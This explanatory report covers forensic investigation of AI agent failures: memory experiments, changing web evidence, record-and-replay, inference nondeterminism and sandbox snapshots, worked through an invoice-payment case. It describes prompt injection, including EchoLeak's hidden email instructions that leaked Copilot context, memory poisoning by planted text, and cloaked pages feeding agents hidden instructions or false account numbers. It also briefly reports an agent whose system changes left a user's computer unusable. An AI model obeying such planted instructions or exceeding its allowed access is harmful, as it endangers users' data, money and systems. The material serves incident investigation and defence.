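PersistBench supplied ready-made memories, but in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents decide what to save. They ran 1,600 tasks with 16 models on two personal assistants, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user made a doubtful claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation, kept the agent's notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

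In one task, the user insists that throwing things away is never right and asks for a method called "Sentimental Archiving", in which people catalog and keep everything. The agent records this preference in its profile of the user. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method, but the agent tells the client to catalog every item.

Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it, and in 35.6% of runs in which it had not. The agents chose what to save, so the two groups could have differed in other ways, but a gap of 28.4 points remained when the researchers compared runs of the same task. A model may also side with a user's view without having any record of it, as in that 35.6%, so an answer that matches a stored belief doesn't prove that memory was responsible.

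The notes often misrecorded what the user had said. In 38.8% of runs, the note stated the claim more authoritatively than the user had, for example by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact about the user's life. In 25.0%, it omitted that the claim came from the user. An investigator who has only the note may therefore overestimate how firmly the user asked for something.

Newer models failed less often. On Hermes-Agent, the failure rate was 70.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. But saved notes still made a large difference. Across the newest models from four developers, the failure rate was 40.8% in runs with a saved claim and 16.8% in runs without one.

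Telling an agent that a claim was wrong did little to reduce failures. For MiniMax-M3 on Hermes-Agent, retracting the claim in conversation lowered the failure rate on new questions about the same subject from 36.3% to 33.6%, and asking the agent to correct or delete its note lowered it to 30.3%. Even after two such requests, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. When a user reports having told the agent to forget something, the claim may still be in the notes, so the file is worth checking.

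A false or harmful note can also come from an attacker who plants text in a web page, email or document. An agent that reads the text may save it, and it can stay in memory for weeks before it affects an unrelated task. Mao and colleagues tested users' claims, not attacks, but their agents acted on notes after the source conversation was gone, and a planted note could work the same way. The session in which the harm occurs might then contain only what looks like an ordinary preference, with no hostile page or email. To find the source, the investigator has to go back to the day the entry first appeared.

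### What a usable memory record contains

For each response, a usable record shows which version of the memory was in use, exactly which items the software put into the context, and where each item came from. In the invoice case, the firm has only the current text of the March preference.

The version matters because the bookkeeper has probably complained to the agent about the payment since then. If the memory updates automatically, it could now contain an entry saying that she wants bank details taken from the invoice, the opposite of what it may have contained in September. She might also have corrected the entry by hand. An entry that still has its March date and wording would be more reassuring, but only a history of changes could show that nobody had edited it and then changed it back.

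The selected items matter because "Please pay this one" has little in common with a sentence about suppliers' websites, so a system that selects by similarity could have missed the preference. A trace showing that the agent went to the supplier's page would suggest that the preference was in the context, but the agent could also have gone there on its own initiative to check the invoice.

The origin of the item shows whether the agent saved what the bookkeeper meant. If the note reads "Always take bank details from the supplier's website", it leaves out her worry about forgeries and doesn't suggest that a genuine invoice might deserve more trust. If the March conversation still exists, it would show what she asked for. If she never made such a request, the investigator would need to look for an email or web page that could have planted the note.

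Rules about what an agent can save to memory can also help narrow down the source of an error. Anthropic states that Claude never saves financial account numbers to memory, even if the user asks. If the firm's agent followed a similar rule, the wrong account number almost certainly came from somewhere else, and memory could at most explain why the agent looked for one on the website.

An investigator can also damage this evidence by asking the agent about the incident, because an ordinary chat may create new memories or change old ones. It is safer to export or copy the memory first. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat can then use the existing memories without adding to them, unless someone later saves it as a regular chat.

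## What if the web page, tool or account has changed since?

The firm in the invoice case can save a copy of its agent's memory today, but it doesn't control the supplier's website, and someone has edited the payment page since September. The page is part of the external state, which is everything an agent reads or changes outside the computer or sandbox it works in, such as websites, mailboxes and payment systems.

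Other people make many of these changes. A supplier corrects a page, or a software company updates a tool so that the same command returns something different. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to include each tool's version and links to archived copies of its public documentation from the time of the incident.

Search results change too. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that the sources AI search services cite vary substantially from one round of sampling to the next. An agent that searched for the supplier's bank details in September may have found a page that the same search no longer returns.

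A mailbox changes whenever mail arrives. If the invoice agent searched for the supplier's name now, it would find the payment reminder as well as the invoice. After reading that the money never arrived, the model may well act differently.

The agent's own actions also change the conditions for a rerun. After the September payment, the firm's balance is lower, its accounts may list the invoice as settled, and the payment system might reject a second payment as a duplicate. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and made system changes that left it unusable.

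### How often web pages disappear or change

*When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (Zhang, 2026) reports the newest measurement. In October 2026, Zhang tried to download the pages at 4,795 web addresses from ExpertQA, a 2023 collection of AI answers whose claims and sources experts had checked. For 11.8% of them, the server reported that the page or site no longer existed. Another 4.2% returned code 200, the web's standard signal for success, but delivered an error message, an unrelated page or a placeholder. In total, 16.0% no longer led to the cited content. A language model sorted the responses and tended to reject slightly too many, so the true figure may be a little lower.

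A page that still loads may have changed. Zhang took claims that their source pages had supported in 2023, kept those whose pages still loaded properly, and had a language model compare them with the current text. The pages no longer supported 5.8% of these claims. The test ignored edits that didn't affect the claim, so the share of pages with any change was presumably higher.

Automated checks can also report changes that never happened. If Zhang had accepted every response with code 200 as the real page, the rate would have been 21.9%. Most of the extra "changes" were bot checks, error messages and empty page frames. Before comparing an old page with a new download, an investigator should check that the download contains the page.

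Most investigations begin within three years, but pages can disappear within months. According to Bailey's summary in *When Online Content Disappears*, the Pew Research Center found that 8% of pages that existed in 2023 were gone by October of that year, and that nearly one in five tweets disappeared from public view within months. A site can also stay online but change so much that an old task no longer works. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of web-agent tasks expired within a year.

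Web archives preserve some of the pages that disappear. For *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), the Internet Archive compared 5.4 million addresses from Pew's study with the Wayback Machine, its collection of dated copies of web pages. About a quarter of the addresses were dead, and the archive had copies of more than half of those. About one in ten of all the addresses were dead and had no copy there. Another 18% were still online but missing from the archive.

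These figures count a page as archived if the Wayback Machine has any copy of it, but an investigator needs a copy from close to the day of the failure. Internet Archive staff say pages are hard to archive if they require a login or payment, rely heavily on scripts or block automated visitors. Some sites refuse the archive altogether. In August 2025, Willison quoted a report that Reddit would block the Wayback Machine from nearly everything except its homepage.

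### Why a later visit is weak evidence

Even a page that nobody has edited may look different to an investigator. In *Beyond time delays*, Ulloa, Mangold and colleagues (2024) measured this difference using German news articles. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved each article as it appeared to them. When they left the page, a server downloaded it again from the same address. The researchers removed menus and advertisements, then measured what share of the text they would have to edit to turn one version into the other.

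In the first round, the two versions differed by 33.8% on average, although hardly any time had passed. Most pairs were either nearly identical or almost entirely different, and the researchers think paywalls and similar barriers were the main cause. The large news site spiegel.de began blocking one of the two download programs partway through the study.

Waiting made less difference. In a later set of visits, the versions differed by 46.6% right away and by 53.1% after 90 days. But news articles rarely change much after publication, so delay probably matters more for pages that people update regularly, such as a page of payment details.

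The content retrieved from a page also depends on the software that opens it. Zhang fetched pages with a simple download and with an automated browser that runs the page's scripts. In 11.4% of the cases where the browser obtained the main content, the simple download did not. The browser failed to obtain it in 6.5% of the cases where the simple download succeeded. An investigator who wants to repeat an agent's visit therefore has to know how the agent fetched the page.

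Logins have a similar effect. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) notes that some content is available only to logged-in users. If the invoice agent had logged in to the supplier's customer area, it might have read something other than the public payment page.

Some sites deliberately show different content to different visitors, which is known as cloaking. *A Whole New World* (2025) explains that a server can choose what to send based on the visitor's browser identification, network address or ability to run scripts. Websites can also buy tools for recognizing AI agents. According to *FP-Agent* (2026), agents are difficult to recognize because many use an ordinary browser and some don't identify themselves. But if a site does recognize an agent, it could send the agent hidden instructions or a false account number and send the investigator's browser a harmless page.

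Whoever planted hostile text can also remove it after an agent has read it. *Should we trust web-scraped data?* (2023) notes that the longer something stays online, the more likely a later download is to catch it. Text posted for one afternoon will probably be gone before anyone investigates, so a clean page three weeks later is little evidence that the page was clean in September. Finding the wrong number still on the page would be better evidence, though someone could have added it after the payment.

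### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw from the first section, shows how much can remain unknown even after researchers publish their findings. The security company Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that instructions hidden in an email could work even if the user never opened it, because Copilot scanned the mailbox in the background. Copilot also hid where the instructions had come from, so a screenshot of the conversation would not have revealed their source.

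Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* explains that the attack could have leaked anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and material Copilot had fetched from the organization's data. Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected.

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the official entry for EchoLeak in a public database of security flaws, adds little. It describes the flaw in one sentence, as a command injection that allowed an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network. The entry gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10, lists exploitation as "none" and has a dash in place of a version number. It also classifies Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. The software runs on the provider's servers, so outsiders can't install the old version and try the attack on it.

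Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that the software around the model had neither filtered out the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output. They couldn't determine how those defenses worked or what kinds of email would get past them. They also couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request or had recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway.

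To find out, they write, investigators would need detailed logs that include the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's outputs. Investigators would also need the model's reasoning traces, and documentation and change logs for the defenses and the fix.

The change logs matter because Copilot's defenses changed several times that year. According to Aim, Microsoft first attempted a fix in April and discovered further problems in May, and the flaw became public on June 11. The same email could have had different effects in March, late April and July, and an investigator who sent it to Copilot today would be testing the repaired product.

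The public documents about EchoLeak have also changed. INCIBE's copy of the record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), last modified in August 2025, classifies the flaw as command injection, while the current GCVE entry uses a broader category of injection flaws. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' account, now appears on another security company's site. It is dated May 31, eleven days before the flaw became public, so the date on a web page doesn't prove when people could first read it.

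Organizations that use Copilot have an audit log that, according to Microsoft, lists the files, messages and sites Copilot referenced, along with the model's name and version. Another field shows whether Microsoft's software detected an injected instruction in one of those items. That would help with attacks the software recognizes, but EchoLeak bypassed several of Copilot's protections, so the field might well have shown nothing.

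The log entries can also be missing. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot activity silently disappears from an organization's monitoring unless a particular data feed is switched on. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes a separate flaw that let users reach files through Copilot without leaving an audit record.

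### What different captures keep

The most reliable way around these problems is to save the page when the agent reads it. Each common capture method saves the page at a different stage on its way to the model. The server first sends files to a browser, which runs the scripts in them and builds a document structure, a tree of the page's text, links and other elements. The browser then draws the page on a screen, and the agent's software passes text, an image or both to the model.

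| Capture | What it keeps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text passed to the model | The exact words the model received | Anything the software cut beforehand, and the page's appearance |
| Screenshot | The visible page at one moment, including words inside images | Hidden text, link addresses and anything outside the frame |
| Document structure | Text and links after scripts have run, often including hidden text | Images and other separate files, and the page's exact appearance |
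| Recording of network traffic | Requests and responses with their times, including data that loads late | What the browser displayed, and the responses' contents if the recorder saved only addresses and headers |
| Web archive file | The server's responses in a standard format that software can display again later | Anything the capture program didn't load, such as content behind a click or login |

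To see directly what an agent's model received, the investigator needs the exact text or screenshot that was passed to it. A screenshot that a person takes of the same page may be a different size and show a different part of the page.

Downloaded text can differ noticeably from the page. Zhang compared the simple download with the automated browser's version for 3,307 pages where both obtained content. The typical download kept 98.5% of the sentences and numerical facts, but 17.3% of downloads lost more than a tenth of them. An account number could easily be among the missing facts. The automated browser also missed main content on 3 of the 47 pages that Zhang opened in a normal desktop browser.

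A network recording or web archive file can show whether the server sent the missing text. If it did, the browser or the agent's software lost it. But a recording of a logged-in session may contain passwords or the codes that keep a user logged in, so whoever stores it has to protect it.

Saving only a checksum, a short code computed from the page's content, takes less storage than saving the whole page. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* used checksums to tell whether cited pages had changed between samples. An investigator can't recover a lost page from its checksum. But if they later find a copy elsewhere, a matching checksum confirms that it is the same as the original, provided both checksums were computed from the content in the same form.

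Page captures leave out the state of other tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers record details of a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses it. They also recommend recording errors, including paywalls and bot detection. Browser snapshots alone may not be enough because they may miss details such as whether the user or the agent agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

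For a payment tool, the state before use includes the balance and any saved payees. During use, the important records are the agent's exact request and the tool's response. A later replay can return that recorded response to the agent without contacting the bank. After the payment request, the investigator also needs the payment's final status, because a response such as "success" may mean only that the bank accepted the request. A snapshot of the agent's own sandbox contains none of the bank's data unless the agent saved some there.

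### What the supplier's page showed in September

In the invoice case, the text passed to the model would show which account number the agent read on the page, but not whether other visitors saw the same number or whether the software had removed something important. For example, if the page listed two accounts and marked one "until August 31" in an image, the model might have received both numbers without the note.

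A network recording or web archive file from the agent's visit would show what the supplier's server sent, including that image if the capture saved it. The document structure would contain both numbers but probably not the words in the image. A screenshot would show the numbers and the note together if they were in the frame, but could miss a hidden instruction to use the old account.

If the firm saved none of these, the Wayback Machine may have copies from before and after the payment. If both show the wrong number, the page probably showed it in September too, although the site may have sent the archive's software a different version. The supplier may have better evidence, since many website systems keep earlier versions of a page and record who changed it and when.

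The firm knows which account received the money, so it can also make a simpler check by asking the supplier whether it owns that account. The bookkeeper said in August that the supplier was changing banks. If the money went to the supplier's old account, the page may have been out of date and corrected later. The old number could also have come from a payee saved in the payment tool, and if so, the page may have been correct all along. A record of the tool's state before the payment, together with the agent's request, would help the firm tell which happened.

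If the supplier doesn't recognize the account, fraud becomes much more likely. The investigator would then need to find out whether every visitor saw the number or only the agent did. An archived copy with the false number would suggest that someone had tampered with the public page. A copy from the same day with the correct number could mean that the site showed the agent a different number, or that the false one was online for only a few hours.

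## How does record and replay work for an AI agent?

Record and replay means saving every input that could vary during a run, so that someone can later repeat the run from the record. If the firm in the invoice case had saved the text of the supplier's page and the bank's response in September, an investigator could run the agent's software again on those copies.

The method comes from software debugging, where programmers use it to study bugs that appear once and then refuse to appear again.

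### Recording only what can vary

*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a free tool that began at Mozilla as a way to debug the Firefox browser. It relies on processors being mostly deterministic, meaning that the same program with the same inputs computes the same results. A recorder therefore only has to save the inputs that arrive from outside and the few things inside that vary, rather than the computation itself.

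On Linux, a program reads files and receives network data by making requests to the operating system, called system calls. During recording, rr runs each system call and saves the result. During replay, it skips the call and puts the saved result into the program's memory, so the program continues exactly as it did the first time without opening any files.

Some variation doesn't pass through system calls. A program can read a time counter directly from the processor, so rr intercepts that instruction and records the value. A program with several threads (strands of work that run at the same time) can also behave differently depending on which thread runs first, so rr runs one thread at a time and records when it switches between them. Programs that do little in parallel take less than twice as long under rr, but highly parallel ones slow down a lot.

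Programmers can also use a replay to answer questions that nobody thought of during the original run. *OmniLink* (2026), a method for testing software that does many things at once, uses rr alongside its own logs. Random choices and time measurements come out the same on every replay, so programmers can stop at the operation that interests them and look at data the log left out.

O'Callahan and colleagues assumed that recorded programs would have bugs but would not sabotage the recording. That assumption may not hold for an agent that can run commands and edit files, so it seems wise to keep the record where the agent can't write to it.

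### Where to record an agent

Most agents use a model on another company's servers, where the agent's operator can't record the computation. To the operator, the model's reply is another outside input. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore treats the model call as the one source of variation that a recorder can't break down. The recorder saves the reply, and the ordinary software around the model can run again using the saved reply.

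*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that records an agent's model calls, tool calls and routing decisions, which are the software's choices about which step comes next. The developer marks each point to record with a line of code. When the run reaches one, Chronicle saves the input, the output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It numbers the records, so the third model call in a loop has its own entry.

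Such a record is far easier to read than rr's, because it contains entries like "pay this amount to this account" instead of thousands of system calls. But the developer has to mark every point that can vary, and any call they forget to mark runs live during a replay. If the agent's own program ran under rr, the recording would include its clock readings and database queries automatically. However, rr's recording fits only the exact program that produced it, since a changed program would make different system calls, while Chronicle can combine old records with new code.

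Chronicle removes secrets and personal data before it saves anything. This protects users, but an investigator should check what the rules removed. If the firm's rules had treated bank account numbers as sensitive, the record of the September payment would lack the number in dispute.

A recorder on the customer's side can also miss what the provider adds or keeps on its servers. Since October 30, 2026, OpenAI's Agents API, a service for running agents, has compacted conversations in the background by default. Developers can also have it remind the model of the current time at intervals. With Anthropic's beta feature for keeping a conversation on the company's servers, each later request sends only the new messages, according to the *Release notes* for November 2. An investigator can still repeat a run with the saved replies, but may be unable to give the model the same context again because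 the customer's record may not contain all of it.

### Why a second call to the model is not a replay

Investigators need the saved replies because sending the same context to the same model again may not reproduce them. A developer can remove the random draw by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software always choose the most probable token, but the replies often still differ because of rounding.

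Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model computes an enormous number of sums, and each can come out slightly differently if the order changes.

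Thinking Machines Lab found that the order of addition changes mainly because batch sizes vary. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. To keep the cores of the graphics processor (GPU) occupied, the software splits up long sums differently for small and large batches. This changes the order in which numbers are added, so the rounding differs slightly. A common explanation is that the GPU's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit.

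Usually this has no visible effect. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer can change with it. The server would repeat its output if it received exactly the same requests from all its customers again, but this is little help to an investigator, who would need to know what other customers were asking the model at the moment of the payment.

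Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect with Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The researchers asked it about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The difference was harmless because both are true, but a near-tie in an agent could decide whether it opens the supplier's website or pays straight from the invoice.

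The company then replaced the parts of the software that depend on batch size with versions that always add numbers in the same order. This made all 1,000 answers identical, but the new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs, like batch size, can change a model's responses. The problem is worse in models that reason before answering, because a small early rounding difference can lead to a different line of reasoning.

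People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can now avoid most of this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. The mode builds on Thinking Machines Lab's work. Shah reports that a local model replays exactly if it uses a fixed seed (the starting value for its random draws) and handles only one request at a time. A different GPU or software version could still change the output.

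Commercial providers promise much less. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a seed setting and a fingerprint that identifies the configuration of the company's servers. If these and all other settings match, outputs will "mostly be identical", but OpenAI doesn't guarantee it. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns that some variation is not uncommon even when the seed and fingerprint match. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, also documents the seed for Google's models as a best effort without a guarantee.

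Even these controls seem to be disappearing. A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. According to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and two related settings, and including them in a request has no effect. A log could therefore show a temperature of 0 that was never applied.

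The model itself may also no longer be available. OpenAI's developer documentation lists December 11, 2026, as the shutdown date for both GPT-5 and o3. After that, outsiders can't repeat a call to either model through the API, however good their records are, but they can still replay a saved reply.

### Full replay, cut-point replay and fresh sampling

People use the word "replay" for at least three operations, and each supports different conclusions.

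In a full replay, every recorded point returns its saved output. Only the ordinary software between those points runs, so the replay needs neither the model nor the bank. If the record is complete, this produces an exact replay, which repeats the original run step for step. An investigator can pause it just before the payment and see which messages, memories and documents the software had assembled.

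A full replay can't show whether the model would make the same choice again, because it reuses the model's saved reply. If that reply contains the wrong account number, the agent will pay the wrong account in every replay, so running twenty replays adds no evidence about the model.

Chronicle's main purpose is cut-point replay, which returns saved outputs at some points and runs new code at others. This is a kind of counterfactual rerun, which means changing one thing to see whether the outcome changes. Developers can use it to check whether a fix would have prevented a past failure.

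Chawla and Koul tested this on six incidents they constructed. In each, a small agent calls the model, then a tool, then the model again, and the tool does something harmful because it lacks a safety check. One agent pays an invoice in the wrong currency, and another sends a payout to an account that someone had substituted for the correct one. In a third, the tool treats a dollar amount as a number of shares and sells about $190,000 of stock instead of the requested $1,000 or so.

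The researchers ran three versions of each tool: the faulty one, one with the missing check added, and one with a harmless edit. A good test should fail the first version and pass the other two. Chronicle returned the model's first reply from the record, so that the tool received the same dangerous request as in the incident, and then ran the tool and the second model call live. It gave the right verdict on all three versions in all six incidents. A baseline that took every output from the record failed all three versions every time, because it never ran the tool's code and so returned the old harmful result even for the repaired tool.

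Next, the researchers introduced 192 small errors into the repaired tools, for example by changing "greater than" to "greater than or equal to". Cut-point replay caught 51 of these and the baseline caught none. Of the 141 errors that cut-point replay missed, 110 made no difference to the recorded case, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. The other 31 changed only details that the test was designed to ignore, such as a status label. None of the missed errors allowed the recorded harmful action to go through.

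Those 110 errors point to a limitation of replay, which tests a repair against only one recorded input. A check that blocks the September payment could still let through a slightly different one in October.

Recording added only 23 microseconds per recorded call, or 0.008% of the 300 milliseconds the researchers assumed a model call takes. They also timed a small real model on a laptop and found no measurable slowdown. But they measured recording in memory, and each record was at most 1.44 kilobytes, or perhaps 250 words. A working agent's context can be hundreds of times longer.

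All six incidents used a fixed stand-in for the model instead of live model calls. Chronicle produced identical full replays 20 times in a row, which confirms that it returns its records correctly but doesn't show how a live model would behave. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, safety checks and tests together, and none of the agents had the loops or retries that complicate real runs. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but they give only a weak indication of how many real failures it would catch.

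Any tool that runs live in a cut-point replay can also do real damage. A payment tool would send the money again unless someone connected it to a test system first.

The remaining operation is to have the model generate a new reply from a recorded conversation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company does this before releasing a new model. OpenAI takes recent conversations from ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used for improving models, removes identifying information, deletes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. Its estimates of how often a model would show unwanted behavior were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

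In the method from *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, everything before the deleted reply stays fixed, including the old model's earlier replies. The new model therefore continues a conversation that another model partly wrote, which can affect its answer because models tend to follow earlier turns closely.

An investigator would take the original model and a single recorded context and sample the next step many times, whereas OpenAI wants to predict how a new model will behave across many conversations. The investigator is aiming for a distributional replay, a set of reruns whose outcomes occur as often as they would have in the original situation. If the agent chose the wrong account in 140 of 200 samples, the September error was probably not a fluke. If it never did, the error could still have been a rare one. OpenAI notes that a failure that happens once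 in ten million conversations is unlikely to show up in a million samples.

Sampling a single reply is straightforward, but continuing an agent's run requires responses from tools. OpenAI used another language model to simulate these responses for 120,000 recorded runs of coding agents used by its employees. The simulating model had access to the original run, the code as it was at the time, and a database of earlier tool calls and their responses. It also had read-only access to some live services.

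Using a model to simulate responses makes sense for estimating how often something happens across thousands of runs, but it is riskier when investigating a single payment. If the fresh run opens a page that the original run never visited, the model has to make up the page's contents, which could include an account number. The investigator should mark such responses as simulated so that nobody later mistakes them for evidence.

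### Four conditions for a valid replay

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, built a tool called SymTrace for systems in which several agents work together. It replays a run from the record up to a chosen step and then continues live. They state four conditions under which the replayed part is valid:

1. The task, the starting state, the program code and the settings are the same as in the original run.
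2. The software between the recorded points always does the same thing when it has the same state and inputs.
3. The record includes every model reply, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
4. The replay returns a saved result only after checking that the new request matches the original in position and content. It also checks each replayed step against the record.

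The model and the websites don't have to be deterministic, because the replay uses their saved outputs.

SymTrace and Chronicle differ most on the fourth condition. Chronicle counts how often the run passes each marked point and stops if there is an extra or missing call. The count doesn't reveal whether two calls have swapped places or a call's content has changed. SymTrace also compares the content and stops at the first mismatch.

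If the invoice agent's software adds stored memories to every model request, and the memory store has changed since September, the software would build a request with the new memories during a replay. SymTrace would stop there and report the difference. A tool that only counted calls would return the September reply and continue. An investigator who then paused the replay to read the context would find memories that the model had never received.

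The first condition is difficult to confirm for a hosted model. Luan and colleagues requested a model named deepseek-v4-flash and recorded that name, but they had no confirmation of which version the provider's server ran. The version doesn't matter much for the replayed part, since the replies come from the record, but it does matter once the run continues live.

None of the four conditions makes the live part of the replay repeat the original run. In one of the team's test cases, a request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run but failed in the replay with the error code for too many requests.

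Replaying a saved response also doesn't recreate the effects of the original action. If a replay returns "payment accepted" and the agent then makes a live call to a test bank to look up that payment, the bank will have no record of it unless someone has first restored the bank to the right state, for instance from a saved copy.

### Replaying the September payment

If the firm had recorded its agent in September, the log might have looked like this.

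| Step | Recorded point | Saved output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | Request to open the supplier's email |
| 2 | Mailbox tool | Invoice for €2,400, account ending in 2093, due September 30 |
| 3 | Model call | Request to open the supplier's payment page |
| 4 | Browser tool | Page text with an account ending in 7716 |
| 5 | Model call | Request to pay €2,400 to the account ending in 7716 |
| 6 | Payment tool | "Accepted" |
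| 7 | Model call | Message to the bookkeeper that the invoice is paid |

A full replay gives the investigator these seven outputs in the same order. The log already shows where the number came from, and the replay adds the complete context the software had put together before step 5.

Suppose the software contains a rule that the developer didn't mark. Before the software passes a payment request to the payment tool, it checks today's date, and if the invoice is overdue, it asks the bookkeeper for approval. In September the invoice wasn't due yet, so the payment went through without a request for approval, and the log contains no record of the check.

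An investigator who replays the run in December gets through the first five steps without trouble. Then the software reads the real clock, finds that the invoice is more than two months overdue, and asks for approval. If the developer marked the approval request as a recorded point, the replay stops because the log contains no such request. Otherwise, the request runs live, and the bookkeeper receives a message asking her to approve an invoice from September. The investigator might suspect that someone had deleted an approval step from the log.

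The recording doesn't meet the third condition, because the date affected the run and the log didn't include it. This is easy to fix afterwards if the log has timestamps, because the investigator can set the software's clock to the time of the original payment and start again.

An unrecorded database read can do more damage because the replay may appear to succeed. Suppose the firm adds a check to the payment tool. The check looks up the supplier in the firm's accounting database and blocks the payment if the account number differs from the saved one. The developer tests it with a cut-point replay that takes the first five steps from the record and runs the new payment tool live, connected to a test bank. The tool blocks the payment, and the developer concludes that the check would have prevented the loss.

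But the tool looked up the supplier in today's database, and the bookkeeper corrected the supplier's entry after the money went missing. If the account ending in 7716 was the supplier's old account, the entry may still have contained it in September, in which case the new check would have found a match and let the payment through. The replay gives no warning, because every recorded request matches and the number of calls is right. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that a replay of a recorded point is faithful only if the point's output depends on nothing except the recorded input, which isn't true of a point that reads a clock or a database.

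If the developer had marked the lookup to be recorded separately, the replay could have returned the entry as it stood in September. Without that recording, the timestamps don't help, and the firm would need a database backup from before the correction.

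## What does a snapshot of an agent's environment capture, and what does it leave out?

The database backup that the firm would need is a snapshot, a saved copy of some state at one moment. While a recording stores the inputs to a run, a snapshot stores what the run had produced by that moment, such as half-finished files, running programs and a list of remaining steps. With a snapshot from just before the failure, an investigator can start there without replaying the earlier steps.

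Most agent software takes snapshots so that the user can return to an earlier point and try again if the agent crashes or breaks something. The software therefore saves what the agent needs to continue, which may not include everything an investigator needs. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 12 such systems by what a restore brings back: the state of the agent's control software, the files in its workspace, or an entire sandbox (an isolated computer for the agent to work in).

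### Three levels of snapshot

LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the state of the software that controls the agent. Developers describe an agent as a series of steps, such as calling the model or running a tool. LangChain's *Checkpointers* explains that after each step, LangGraph stores a checkpoint with the messages so far, intermediate results, the time and the steps that come next. By default, it doesn't limit how many checkpoints it keeps. But one of its three saving modes saves only when the run ends, so there are no intermediate states to examine.

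To restore a run, the developer picks an earlier checkpoint. LangGraph then reruns only the steps after it, including calls to the model and to outside services. If the developer edits the saved state first, LangGraph stores the edit as a new checkpoint and leaves the old one intact, which is useful for testing how a change would have affected the run. The checkpoints don't include files or running programs. Long-term memory is also kept separately, in what LangChain calls "stores". A September checkpoint would therefore contain the bookkeeper's March preference only if the software had copied it into the saved state.

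Cline, a coding agent that runs inside a programmer's editor, saves snapshots of workspace files. Cline's *Checkpoints* describes a hidden copy of the project in Git, the standard program for tracking versions of files. By default, Cline updates this copy after every file edit or command. The saved versions remain after the editor closes, with no default limit on how long they are kept. A user can restore the files, delete the messages after a chosen point, or both. The user can also compare versions without restoring anything, which is safer for an investigator. The snapshots leave out running programs, installed software and files outside the project.

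Some similar products save less. Roo Code omits changes the user makes by hand outside a task. Hermes, one of the two assistants in Mao and colleagues' memory experiments, keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project and skips files larger than 10 MB.

E2B, which rents out cloud sandboxes, offers the broadest of the three levels. Its snapshots capture all of a sandbox's files and memory, including running programs and the data they have loaded. E2B takes a snapshot only when the developer's program requests one. According to E2B's *Sandbox snapshots*, the sandbox pauses briefly, loses its open network connections and then continues. The snapshot remains until someone deletes it. Restoring it starts a new sandbox and leaves the original running, so an investigator can experiment on several copies.

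Without a snapshot, a sandbox may last only minutes. E2B shuts each one down after five minutes, unless the developer sets a different time, and discards its contents. Developers can have E2B pause the sandbox instead, which keeps it indefinitely unless someone sets a deletion time. A pause normally saves memory as well as files, but E2B's *Sandbox persistence* notes that an automatic pause may save only the files if the server stays busy with an earlier snapshot.

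Other systems discard most of the sandbox on purpose. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes software that releases sandboxes between actions to save resources. The software keeps designated folders and rebuilds everything else from a standard template, so a file the agent left elsewhere could be gone by its next action.

Even a complete copy of a sandbox can lack the conversation, because the software that controls the agent often runs on another machine. An investigator may then need a LangGraph checkpoint for the conversation and an E2B snapshot for the sandbox, both from the same moment.

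### Saving only what has changed

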